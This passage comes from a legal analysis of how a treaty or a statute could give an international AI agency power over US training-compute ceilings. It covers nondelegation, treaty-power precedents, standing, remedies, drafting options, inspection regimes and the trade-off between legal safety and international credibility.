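The nondelegation doctrine comes from Article I of the Constitution, which gives the legislative powers to Congress, while Article II gives the power to make treaties to the President and two thirds of the Senate. If the example agency drew its authority from a self-executing treaty, its lawyers could argue that the doctrine does not apply because Congress had delegated nothing. The major questions doctrine would hardly matter either, because courts use it to read unclear statutes, and the treaty could name the agency and list its powers.

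This argument is serious, but it is much stronger for a ceiling the Senate has seen and approved than for one the agency adopts later.

### What the treaty power adds

The main precedent is the US Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Congress had passed a law regulating the hunting of migratory birds, and federal district courts had held it invalid on the theory that the birds belonged to the states. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Great Britain to protect birds that migrated between the United States and Canada. Congress then passed a second law to carry out the treaty, which banned killing, capturing or selling the birds except as the Secretary of Agriculture allowed. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing that law.

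Missouri lost 7–2. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the Constitution expressly gives the federal government power to make treaties, and that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass a law to carry it out. He thought the country had a major interest in the birds because they provided food and ate insects. It could protect that interest "only by national action in concert with that of another power".

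Supporters of an AI treaty could say the same about training runs, since a limit in one country does little good if developers elsewhere ignore it. But *Holland* was about how much power the federal government has over the states. Congress can almost certainly regulate large training runs under its power over interstate commerce, so it doesn't need a treaty for that. The agency's lawyers would have to argue that a treaty can also overcome limits on who may hold federal power, a question *Holland* did not decide.

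McGinnis makes a historical argument for this further step. In the founding era, he writes, treaties covered every kind of agreement between nations, including confederations that governed some of their members' affairs jointly. The Jay Treaty of 1794 set up commissions with Britain to settle matters such as Americans' debts to British subjects. The commissions' decisions were "conclusive", although the Senate had approved only a minority of the commissioners. One congressman complained that the treaty had created "a kind of supreme court of appeals" unknown to American law. Alexander Hamilton had already argued, in an essay defending the treaty, that the treaty power was broad enough to create such tribunals.

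McGinnis concludes that the United States may give an international body power over people at home, but only by treaty. He sees the Senate's two-thirds vote as compensation for the control that voters lose afterwards. He thinks this requirement is appreciably but not hugely harder to meet than the one for ordinary legislation, because a filibuster can already force a bill's supporters to find sixty votes.

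The Jay Treaty is weaker evidence for the example agency than McGinnis suggests. The debt commissioners could make awards that required the US government, rather than the individual debtors, to pay large sums, but they did not tell private Americans what they could do.

### What a treaty cannot do

A treaty cannot take away constitutional rights. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) concerned two American women whom military courts had tried for murdering their husbands, servicemen stationed in England and Japan. Agreements with both countries allowed such trials. The Supreme Court first upheld the trials, then reheard the case and decided that they violated the right to a jury (Bradley 2016, *The Supreme Court as a Filter Between International Law and American Constitutionalism*). Four Justices wrote that no international agreement can give any branch of government power "free from the restraints of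 the Constitution". A majority relied on that statement in 1988, when it struck down a ban on certain protest signs near foreign embassies.

An AI developer would therefore keep its constitutional rights whatever the treaty's terms. For example, the Fourth Amendment would limit searches of its data center. Congress addressed this limit for chemical weapons inspections by requiring a warrant from a US judicial official if a site's owner refuses entry.

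It is less clear whether the "restraints" in *Reid* include the rules on delegation. McGinnis thinks a treaty must respect the Bill of Rights, which came later and limited the powers in the original Constitution, but can escape some of the rules about the structure of government. *Reid* does not fit this distinction neatly, because it relied partly on Article III's jury guarantee, which was in the original Constitution. A judge who read "restraints" broadly could include the structural rules too.

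The Constitution may also limit what a treaty can be about. In 1890, the Supreme Court said that the treaty power could not authorize "a change in the character of the government". A developer would probably quote that phrase, but it is too vague to decide much. Justices Thomas, Scalia and Alito later argued that treaties must concern international matters. *An Intersubjective Treaty Power* (Hollis, 2015) also argues that the Constitution requires some such connection. An agreement to limit dangerous AI in every member country should meet that test fairly easily, even though each training run takes place inside one country.

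The three Justices set out their view in *Bond v. United States* (2014), which shows how courts may treat a statute that carries out a treaty. A Pennsylvania woman had tried to poison another woman in a private dispute. Prosecutors charged her under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covered any chemical that could cause death, injury or temporary incapacity. Read literally, the statute applied. The Court still ruled for her, because it would not assume, without a clear indication, that Congress had meant to take over the prosecution of purely local crimes. It did not overrule *Holland*.

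The lesson for an AI statute is mostly to define its terms precisely. Bradley complains that Congress "essentially photocopied" the chemical weapons treaty into US law. If an AI statute copied a treaty's ban on "assisting" unlicensed training, a court might not apply it to a local electrician who had wired the building. A court would have much less room to read a numerical ceiling narrowly.

Bradley also notes a limit on even the simplest treaty. American lawyers have long assumed that nobody can be convicted of a crime under a treaty alone, and that Congress must define the offense and set the penalty. So if the members of the example agency want prison terms for developers who ignore the ceiling, they will need the approval of the House of Representatives, which does not vote on treaties.

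### A treaty that keeps changing

The Senate consents to the text of a treaty, but the example agency would go on making decisions for years, and none of them would go back to the Senate. If the agency lowered its ceiling and courts enforced the new figure, the treaty would in effect have changed. A limit that senators had approved for a few enormous runs would now apply to many smaller ones. The D.C. Circuit raised this as one of two constitutional problems in *NRDC v. EPA*, the methyl bromide case.

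The agency's lawyers would answer that changing the ceiling did not amend the treaty. The treaty let members change the ceiling by a two-thirds vote, the Senate agreed to that procedure, and the members followed it. The lawyers would add that because the Constitution makes treaties the supreme law of the land, a decision under the treaty has the treaty's force, much as a regulation has the force of the statute that authorizes it.

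Harrison (2006), in *International Adjudicators and Judicial Independence*, shows the flaw in this reasoning by imagining a statute that lets a panel of environmental law professors settle all disputes about the meaning of the Clean Air Act, with no appeal. The statute is supreme law and the panel acts under it, so by the same logic its rulings should bind everyone. But nearly every lawyer would call that statute unconstitutional. Harrison is writing about tribunals, not bodies that set technical limits, but his example shows that authority must both come from a valid source and go to a recipient that the Constitution allows.

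A court that accepted the treaty route might still apply the nondelegation doctrine. Van Alstine argues that self-executing treaties are most like ordinary legislation, so courts may accept a delegation in a treaty if it is deliberate and limited, as they do with statutes. He was defending delegation to federal courts, which is much easier to defend than delegation to the example agency. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* gives some support to the same approach, suggesting that a court might find no intelligible principle if an organization can amend its own treaty without unanimous consent or any other constraint. A treaty that let the agency move the ceiling only between 10^26 and 10^28, and only to prevent a stated harm, would be safer.

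Governments had to solve a similar problem in shipping and aviation, where technical rules go out of date faster than legislatures can ratify new ones. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, keeps its technical rules in annexes. The parties can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote in a committee of the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency. The amendment counts as accepted after a fixed period, usually at least ten months, unless a third of the parties object or the objectors have half of the world's merchant tonnage. A country can also exempt itself by declaring in time that it does not accept the amendment.

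In 2006 the Senate consented to a MARPOL annex that capped sulfur in ships' fuel at 4.5 percent. In October 2008 the parties agreed to lower the cap to 3.5 percent from 2012 and to 0.5 percent from 2020. The new caps became treaty obligations in July 2010, after the time for objections had run out, and the Senate never voted on them. A US statute makes it a crime to violate MARPOL knowingly, and defines MARPOL to include amendments that have entered into force for the United States. An operator can therefore commit a federal crime by burning fuel that the 2006 text allowed.

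This closely resembles the example agency's power to lower its ceiling, but under MARPOL the United States can reject a change to the annexes. Congress told the Secretary of State to decide how to respond to proposed changes, after consulting the officials who enforce the rules. Changes to the treaty's main articles still go to the Senate. If the Secretary had rejected the sulfur limits in time, they would not have bound the United States. Failing to object is a weak form of approval, but a named American official is responsible for it.

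Alaska challenged the arrangement in court after the parties created a zone of stricter fuel limits off North American coasts, arguing among other things that the change needed the Senate's consent. A federal district court dismissed the suit in *Alaska v. Kerry* (2013). That ruling does not bind other courts, but it offers some support for treaties that let a country opt out of new technical rules.

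The example agency has no such opt-out. Adding an objection procedure would make the scheme easier to defend in an American court, but every other member would get the same right. China could then reject a lower ceiling as easily as the United States could. Shipping can tolerate some objections because a country that rejects a fuel rule still has to satisfy the ports its ships visit, but an AI developer can train a dangerous model without sending anything abroad.

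### Bradley's presumption

In 2003 Bradley proposed a way for the United States to join such bodies without settling all these constitutional questions. Courts would presume that an international body's decisions are not self-executing, so they would have no force against people in the United States "unless and until they are implemented by Congress" (quoted by McGinnis).

In a later essay, Bradley explains why he thinks international decisions need what he calls a filter. Many international bodies can update a treaty without new ratifications. They have no equivalent of the US statute that makes federal agencies follow fair procedures, and often no court reviews their work. The executive branch represents the United States in them, so Congress has even less influence over their decisions than over the original treaty. With a filter, Congress could still adopt a decision and rewrite its vague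 terms so that they work in American law.

Because this is a presumption, a treaty could probably override it with clear enough words. Harrison wants a firmer rule for international tribunals, under which no treaty could give their rulings direct force in domestic law. He fears that a President and Senate could set up a tribunal with a few pliant countries and use it to avoid independent judges, whereas most critics fear that foreigners will control Americans. He points to the International Whaling Commission, where Japan won support partly by encouraging countries with no interest in whaling to join and vote with it. The example agency would be a poor tool for avoiding independent judges, because the United States can lose a vote in it, but countries with no AI industry might well trade their votes there. Julian Ku, the critic of international delegation, would also go further than Bradley.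 In Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), Ku explained that he and John Yoo favor a presumption against self-execution that covers most modern treaties, not just the decisions of international bodies.

In *The new confederalism*, David Golove disputes the premise behind much of this work, that under the Constitution only officials answerable to American voters may govern Americans. He finds no such rule in the text, and he argues that the founders did not believe in one. They had lived under the Articles of Confederation, which they regarded as a kind of treaty among the states. In most states, the legislature alone had approved the Articles. The Confederation Congress had also considered joining a confederation with friendly European powers, and expressed no doubt about its authority to do so. On Golove's account, the founders thought that creating a new national government required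 the people's direct approval, but joining a confederation did not.

If Golove is right, a treaty could create a body much like the example agency, which decides by majority vote and whose decisions take effect automatically in the United States.

Harrison replies that the treaty power of 1787 was a new invention, so it need not include everything that earlier treaty powers did. British treaties had no effect in domestic law until Parliament acted. The American states had no settled practice, and the first constitutions of Delaware and Georgia did not mention treaties. The framers departed from British practice by letting some treaties become domestic law without further legislation, and they put great weight on the separation of powers. Harrison thinks a power to join confederations that bind the country only internationally would fit that design.

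Golove seems right that the founders had no general objection to international bodies with real power. But Harrison gives good reasons to hesitate before going further and concluding that the founders let the President and the Senate subject private Americans to such a body. Golove is not an originalist and does not claim that the founders' views should settle the matter today.

### What the presumption would cost

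A more practical reply is that Congress might not act. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, points out that countries create international institutions partly so that their obligations can keep up with technology. If each decision waits for Congress, much of that benefit disappears. Daugirdas describes three kinds of statute that Congress could pass:

- It could implement each decision separately. This raises no delegation problem, because Congress itself adopts the rule, but it requires a steady stream of new laws.
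- It could promise in advance to implement everything the body decides. This is quick, but it brings back the objection that the D.C. Circuit raised in *NRDC v. EPA*. Daugirdas thinks the court was wrong.
- It could authorize the executive branch to implement decisions without requiring it to. An American official would then make the choice, but Congress would have less influence over what the United States did in the body.

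The first kind of statute would be almost useless for an AI agreement that depends on fast orders. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would pass 10^25 operations in a little over a day at full speed, and in less than four days at a third of that speed. If the agency ordered a stop on Monday, the run could be well over the limit before a congressional committee scheduled a hearing. A thirty-day emergency change to the limits, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, would normally expire before Congress voted on it.

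The third kind is much faster, since the Secretary of Commerce could sign an order within hours, though other countries could not count on the signature. Bradley's presumption allows quick action but makes it depend on an American official whom the other members do not control.

The Senate could also settle whether the agency's later decisions are self-executing, so that courts would not have to rely on a presumption. Mulligan explains that the Senate may attach conditions to its consent, and the President cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. A short declaration that the decisions are not self-executing would remove any doubt. A declaration that they are self-executing would answer Bradley's argument, but a developer could still argue that the Senate had no power to agree to self-execution.

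### Two ceilings

Suppose the Senate consents to a treaty that creates the example agency, sets the first ceiling at 10^27 operations, and states clearly that US courts must enforce both this ceiling and any later one. Also suppose Congress passes a statute that penalizes training above "the ceiling in force" without a license.

The first ceiling is very likely valid, because the President and both houses of Congress knew the number when they approved it. A developer's remaining arguments would be about its individual rights. But this reasoning applies only to the number. The agency decides later whether a particular company may train above it, so licenses raise the same difficulty as a new ceiling.

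Two years later, twenty of the thirty members vote to cut the ceiling to 10^25. The United States votes against the cut. An American developer is about to start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which was lawful without a license under the first ceiling but is thirty times the new limit.

If McGinnis or Golove is right, the new ceiling binds the developer because the treaty gave the agency power to set it. A court that applied Bradley's presumption might find that the treaty's clear words were enough to overcome it. The developer would then argue that the Constitution does not allow the Senate to consent in advance to a number nobody had yet chosen, and that the penalty statute has the same defect because Congress had not seen the number either.

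The treaty improves the agency's chances. Two thirds of the Senate would have openly accepted the arrangement, a larger majority than a statute needs, and judges might hesitate to undo it. But *Holland* upheld rules that an American cabinet member wrote, and the sulfur limits took effect only after an American official had the chance to refuse them. The ceiling of 10^25 would have been set without any American official accepting it. A court would probably decline to enforce it against the developer, though this is far from certain because there is no close precedent.

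The United States would still be obligated to the other members to obey the new limit, and Congress could meet that obligation by writing 10^25 into a statute. The developer would need about five weeks to finish its run on a hundred thousand H100 chips at full speed.

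## How could a handover be written to survive a lawsuit?

A court can rule on the example agency's ceiling only in a suit it has the power to hear. Federal courts decide actual disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably relieve. A developer that has received a stop order easily meets this test. If it rents 100,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each, it loses $4.8 million for each day they sit idle, and the loss ends when a judge lifts the order.

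### Who else could sue

Members of the public would find it much harder to establish standing. The D.C. Circuit at first dismissed the Natural Resources Defense Council's methyl bromide suit because it thought the yearly risk to any one member was trivial. EPA's own expert then told the judges that lifetime risk was a better measure, and EPA put the lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer from its rule at 1 in 129,000. Judge Randolph inferred that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer, which was enough for standing. A group that thinks an AI ceiling is too high would need a similar estimate. Both sides in the methyl bromide case relied on the same quantitative model of the harm, and nobody has a model that good for training runs.

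People who object to the transfer itself face the same hurdle. NAFTA panels replaced US courts in reviewing American decisions on import duties, and the American Coalition for Competitive Trade, a nonprofit that wanted to protect jobs, argued that the panels were unconstitutional. The D.C. Circuit dismissed its suit in *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton* (Wald, 1997). The coalition said that its members had lost their jobs because of panel decisions, but it could not show that a particular panel had caused a particular loss, and it had no evidence that any member had ever taken part in a panel case.

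Congress had also restricted these suits by statute. Only a participant in a panel case could challenge the system, and it had to sue in the D.C. Circuit within 30 days after the government announced the end of the case. Wald upheld the restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* (1998) quotes the court's warning that a complete ban on judicial review of constitutional claims would raise serious due process concerns. An AI statute could copy the restrictions. A developer under a stop order could still sue, but one court would rule early instead of several courts giving conflicting answers.

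At least four challenges to the panels between 1992 and 2006 ended without a ruling on the main constitutional issue. One plaintiff filed in the wrong court. A coalition of lumber producers that had lost a panel case withdrew its 1994 suit after the United States and Canada started negotiating. Wald dismissed the third suit. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit found that it had no jurisdiction over another suit by the lumber producers, according to *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Challenge to NAFTA* (2006). The government should not expect the same luck with an AI developer, because the obvious settlement would be to let the run continue, and the government could not offer that if the example agency had the final word.

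### Would a court leave the issue to Congress?

Under the political question doctrine, a plaintiff with standing can still lose if the court thinks that the Constitution leaves the issue to Congress and the President, or that judges have no legal standard for deciding it. The doctrine ended another case about NAFTA, in which the United Steelworkers and a group that promotes American goods argued that the whole agreement was void because Congress had approved it as an ordinary statute. The Senate vote was 61 to 38, five short of the two thirds that a treaty needs.

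In *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (Fletcher, 2001), the Eleventh Circuit held that the unions had standing. They had good evidence that NAFTA had eliminated jobs in their industries, much of it from the government's own reports. The court could also order lower officials to stop applying the agreement, so it did not need to order the President to withdraw from it. On that reasoning, a company that sells chips to AI developers might also be able to challenge the example agency if it could show that the ceiling had reduced its sales.

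But the court refused to decide whether NAFTA should have been a treaty. The Constitution does not define "treaty", and the only test the unions could offer was that "major and significant" agreements must be treaties. Fletcher thought that judges who applied such a test would be making policy.

An ordinary statute is therefore safer than McGinnis's theory suggests, because a court might never reach his argument that only a treaty can give an international body power over Americans. But the decision covers commercial agreements, and Fletcher accepted that some other agreements may need the Senate's consent. An agreement to limit AI training is partly about commerce and partly like arms control, so the decision might not protect it.

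The doctrine probably would not block a nondelegation claim. Fletcher had little doubt that courts must strike down international agreements that violate the Constitution's express terms. Judges also have standards for reviewing delegations, even if they apply them generously. And a developer challenging a stop order would be asking what the law requires of it, which courts routinely decide.

### What a winning developer would get

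In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a federal court generally may not stop the government from enforcing a policy against everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) explains that an injunction may go only as far as the plaintiffs need for complete relief. If one developer won an injunction, the Justice Department could keep enforcing the ceiling against its competitors until they sued too. Few companies train frontier AI, so the others might all sue within weeks, and a Supreme Court ruling would settle the law for all of them.

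Courts also have a broader remedy when the defendant is a federal agency. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and for decades they have read this as allowing them to vacate a rule, which cancels it for everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) reports that when the government challenged this reading in 2022, Chief Justice Roberts replied that D.C. Circuit judges routinely vacate regulations.

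The future of the practice is uncertain, although *CASA* expressly left it alone. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief Available Under the APA* describes one decision upholding it. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment argues that under *CASA*'s logic, a court can vacate a rule only if the plaintiff cannot get complete relief any other way. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reported that the Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide the matter.

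The wording of an AI statute affects the remedy a court can give. If the Secretary of Commerce adopts each ceiling by regulation, a court that finds a mistake in the Secretary's reasoning could cancel the ceiling for the whole industry. If the example agency's figure binds developers without the Secretary, there may be no federal agency action to vacate, and the court would probably protect only the developer who sued. The first approach has the stronger constitutional defense but may carry the larger risk from an ordinary procedural error. Congress could reduce that risk by telling courts to leave a ceiling in place while the Secretary corrects the mistake, as lower courts already do in limited circumstances. Congress could also have the President adopt the ceiling, because the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, but developers would lose a useful protection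 against careless decisions.

If a developer won its lawsuit, the United States would still be bound by its promise to the other members. Fletcher noted that even if a court declared NAFTA unconstitutional, the duties to Mexico and Canada would arguably remain. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has signed but not ratified, makes an exception when a country's consent plainly violated a fundamental rule of its own law about making treaties. American law professors have debated the delegation problem for a quarter of a century, so a violation would hardly be plain. The other members could therefore accuse the United States of a breach while an American court barred the government from complying.

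### Five ways to write the statute

Suppose Congress keeps the careful mandate for a federal AI agency, with its purpose of preventing a thousand or more deaths in a single incident and its first ceiling of 10^27 operations. It then has to say what happens when the example agency wants to change the ceiling or stop a run. It could choose among these provisions:

- Direct orders: "A developer shall obey any order that the Agency issues to it under the Agreement. The Attorney General may sue for a penalty of $10 million for each day of disobedience."
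- Automatic adoption: "No one may begin an unlicensed training run above the ceiling that the Agency has in force on that day. For this purpose the ceiling is never below 10^26 operations or above 10^28."
- American review: "Within 14 days after the Agency changes its ceiling, the Secretary of Commerce shall adopt the new figure, adopt another between 10^26 and 10^28, or keep the old one, whichever best serves the purpose of this Act. The Agency's figure has no effect in domestic law until the Secretary adopts it."
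- Certified facts: "The ceiling is 10^27 operations. It becomes 10^26 ten days after the Agency certifies that a model trained with less than 10^27 has shown a dangerous capability on a test listed in section 4, unless the Secretary finds that the certificate is wrong."
- A vote in Congress: "A change in the ceiling takes effect when a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Each house shall vote on the resolution, without amendment, within 30 days after the President submits it."

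Today's Supreme Court would probably accept the last three. The table also shows how each would do if Gorsuch's or Thomas's view became law.

| | Intelligible principle | Outside recipient | Gorsuch | Thomas | Major questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | Passes if the statute lists the grounds for an order | Probably fails, because no American official can overrule the agency | Fails, because foreign officials judge the risk | Fails, because Congress has not made the rule | Passes, because the power is explicit |
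| Automatic adoption | Passes, with a purpose and a range | More likely to fail than succeed, because no American official accepts the figure | Probably fails, because the agency chooses whom to regulate | Fails, because Congress has not chosen the figure | Passes for the ceiling |
| American review | Passes | Passes, because the Secretary decides | Uncertain, because the range leaves a policy choice | Probably fails, because Congress must make the rule itself | Passes for the ceiling |
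| Certified facts | Passes, because Congress chose both figures | Probably passes, because the Secretary can reject the certificate | Probably passes if the test is objective | Probably passes, because Congress wrote both rules | Passes |
| A vote in Congress | No delegation | No delegation | Passes | Passes | Does not arise |

A milder form of direct orders would route them through the US government. The NAFTA panels gave their instructions to the Commerce Department and the International Trade Commission, which then had to act consistently with them. Congress could similarly make the example agency send its stop orders to the Secretary, who would have to pass them on. Because the Secretary would have no discretion, this would do little to solve the private nondelegation problem. It might help a little with the separate objection that anyone who exercises significant federal authority must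 be a properly appointed officer. According to the Congressional Research Service, most scholars who examined the panel system when it was first proposed thought it was sound, partly because the United States had long accepted international arbitration and claims commissions. A body that regulates future conduct is further from those precedents.

The range in the automatic adoption draft reduces the delegation problem but doesn't solve it. The example agency could no longer impose a ceiling of 10^25 on American developers, but its members could still choose any figure from 10^26 to 10^28 over American objections. The drug-scheduling provision is the nearest precedent, and even that provision lets the US Attorney General choose among schedules.

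An explicit statute can still raise a major questions problem later. Suppose the example agency decides that "training" includes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, and the Secretary adopts that definition. A law about a few very large training runs would then cover much of the industry's everyday business, and a court could reasonably ask whether Congress had authorized that. The drafters should define training in the statute and list the powers they do not mean to give.

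The certified facts draft needs the most technical skill to write. It works like the early trade laws that set two outcomes and let the President find out which applied. A test such as "gives accurate instructions for at least 40 of these 50 steps in making a pathogen" leaves little to judgment, whereas "poses a serious biological risk" would bring back the policy choice the draft is meant to avoid. The drawback is that Congress has to predict the danger, because the ceiling would stay the same if a model had a harmful ability that the listed tests did not measure.

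Congress already uses the last method for trade agreements, which both houses approve by majority vote (Grimmett, 2008, *Why Certain Trade Agreements Are Approved as Congressional-Executive Agreements*). Under the "fast track" rules that applied to NAFTA, neither house could amend the agreement. But each house can change its own rules. In April 2008 the House suspended the timetable for an agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011. Congress also cannot save time by letting the new ceiling take effect unless one house objects. The Supreme Court struck down such a one-house veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), because Congress has to act through both houses and send its decision to the President.

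Neither of the two safest drafts works for licenses. Congress cannot sensibly vote on each application, and a certificate about one existing model does not settle whether another company may build a new one. A federal official would have to grant the licenses, with advice from the example agency, and would also have to sign stop orders.

### What the inspection laws do

The certified facts draft depends on foreign inspectors getting into American data centers. Congress has dealt with foreign inspections twice, for chemical weapons and for nuclear materials, and its solutions would be easy to adapt.

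The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets inspectors from the treaty's organization in The Hague visit private chemical plants, accompanied by US officials. The government first asks for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which it can get without evidence of wrongdoing. Another member country can request a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects. If the owner refuses that, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. An owner who still keeps the inspectors out violates a US statute and faces penalties under US law.

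The inspectors report what they find, but they cannot close a plant or punish its owner. Congress also let the companies sue the US government for damage an inspector causes. An AI developer would want at least that much protection, since an inspector who leaked a model's weights could destroy most of the model's value.

Congress used a similar approach in 2006 for a protocol that widened the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) access to civilian nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors need consent or a warrant, and the United States may exclude activities of direct national security significance. The IAEA checks what happens to nuclear material, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides who may run a reactor. Under the same division for AI, international inspectors would count computing operations and a federal agency would issue the licenses.

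These laws are good precedents for fact-finding, but they have not been severely tested. No country requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years, so American judges have not had to decide how much a foreign government's suspicion counts as evidence. Even this modest transfer has critics. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* cites an article by John Yoo on whether the treaty violates the Constitution's rules on appointing officers.

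The 1998 Act also shows how Congress can weaken a treaty commitment while implementing it. The Act lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, but the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. A President who used the exception would probably put the United States in breach, and other countries could write the same exception into their own laws. If thirty countries did this under an AI treaty, the treaty would not reassure anyone about military data centers.

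Data centers would need extra rules. Chemicals often leave traces that an inspector can find days later, but an operator could delete the logs of a training run while the government was applying for a warrant. The statute should require developers to keep records that they cannot secretly alter, and could make permanent monitoring a condition of a license.

### What legal safety costs abroad

An American veto makes the agreement slower and less believable. The loss of speed is easy to estimate. At full speed, a hundred thousand H100 chips perform about 8.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so the delays in the sample provisions would allow the following amounts of training:

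| | Delay before a new ceiling applies | Operations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic adoption | One day | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Certified facts | 10 days | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| American review | 14 days | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| A vote in Congress | 30 days or more | At least 2.6 × 10^26 |

A developer could thus start and finish a run above a proposed ceiling of 10^26 during a 14-day review. Real clusters run more slowly, but the largest developers have more chips than this.

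The credibility of the American promise is harder to measure. China would limit its developers in return for that promise, and would want to know whether the United States would honor it when it became difficult to keep. Under the American review draft, that would depend on the Secretary of Commerce, who serves a President who may have campaigned against the agreement. The other members would want the same right to refuse the example agency's decisions, so its two-thirds vote would produce only a recommendation.

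Some agreements might be impossible on those terms. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* uses methyl bromide as an example. Countries could not agree in advance on how to phase it out, so they gave their later meetings the power to make exceptions. Governments know even less about which limits on AI they will need in five years, and a treaty that gives no one the power to adjust those limits might not be worth signing.

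However, methyl bromide also provides some evidence that a country can keep a promise its own courts will not enforce. The D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions were not enforceable in US courts, yet EPA kept making rules to implement them, and by 2006 the United States had cut its use of the pesticide to less than 39 percent of the 1991 level. Keeping such a promise is easier for a pesticide, though, than for a technology that governments think could decide a war.

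Legal safety and credibility also conflict less than they first seem to, because a promise that an American court strikes down is not credible either. Suppose China's lawyers think that automatic adoption has a 60 percent chance of failing in court, and that a Secretary would adopt nine out of ten of the ceilings the agency proposed. The American review draft would then be the more reliable promise, even though it gives the United States a way out. Automatic adoption would be more reliable under a President who was hostile to the agreement and rejected most of the agency's proposals.

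### Narrowing the gap

Congress could recover some of the speed by letting the Secretary act first and review later. The statute could authorize the Secretary to suspend new runs above a proposed ceiling for 14 days at the example agency's request. An American official would make that decision within hours, before it bound anyone, so the arrangement should survive even under the Fifth Circuit's view of the horseracing law. The full review would take place while the chips were used for other work. The Secretary could use the same power for an urgent stop order.

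The Commerce Department could make the Secretary's decisions more predictable by publishing a regulation that explains what evidence would lead it to adopt a lower ceiling, such as two independent laboratories finding the same dangerous capability. Federal agencies generally have to follow their own regulations until they change them, which takes time and public notice. Other governments could read the standard before they voted and would know quickly if the Secretary had departed from it. The regulation would still have to require the Secretary to check the evidence. If it promised to accept whatever the international agency decided, it would amount to automatic adoption without the approval from Congress that *U.S. Telecom* requires.

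The treaty could penalize refusal. If the Secretary rejected a ceiling, the other members might be free to exceed it too, or to withhold chips and manufacturing equipment from American companies. No US court would have to enforce these penalties. Letting other members exceed the ceiling is a crude remedy, though, because it would respond to one dangerous training run by permitting more.

A severability clause sets out what happens to the rest of a statute if a court finds one part unconstitutional. Congress wrote an unusually good one for the NAFTA panels in *19 USC 1516a*. If a court struck down the duty to follow panel decisions, the President could instead "accept, as a whole" each decision, and the agencies would then have to carry it out. An AI statute could similarly start with automatic adoption and fall back on American review. To avoid a gap, it should keep the last American-approved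 ceiling in force until the Secretary acts.

The President weakened the NAFTA fallback by accepting all future panel decisions in advance. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a plaintiff who won might therefore gain very little, which was presumably the aim. But a court that had just objected to the lack of an American decision might not accept a blanket approval made before the dispute arose. An AI fallback would be safer if the Secretary had to consider each ceiling separately.

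Developers could also agree by contract to obey the example agency. The agency's authority over them would then come from their consent rather than from Congress. American courts regularly enforce awards by arbitrators abroad, so the contract could send disputes to a standing tribunal that could rule within a day. A company can also waive many of its rights by contract, including its right to insist on a warrant.

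The consent has to be real. In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court treated the coal code as coercive because producers, though they had technically joined it, did so to avoid the tax. The federal government could probably refuse to buy AI from companies that did not sign, at least if it had an ordinary purchasing reason. A law that denied chips to every company that refused to sign would look much more like the coal tax. If the government used its power to make companies sign, their consent might not save the scheme, because the Court held in 1986 that private parties cannot cure a violation of the separation of powers by agreeing to it.

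Contracts could take effect before Congress passed anything, and they would cover direct orders, which are the hardest power to transfer by statute. But they bind only the companies that sign. If five of six frontier developers accepted a training ceiling of 10^26 operations, the sixth could lawfully train a model with ten times as much computation, and the other five would have a strong commercial reason not to renew their contracts.
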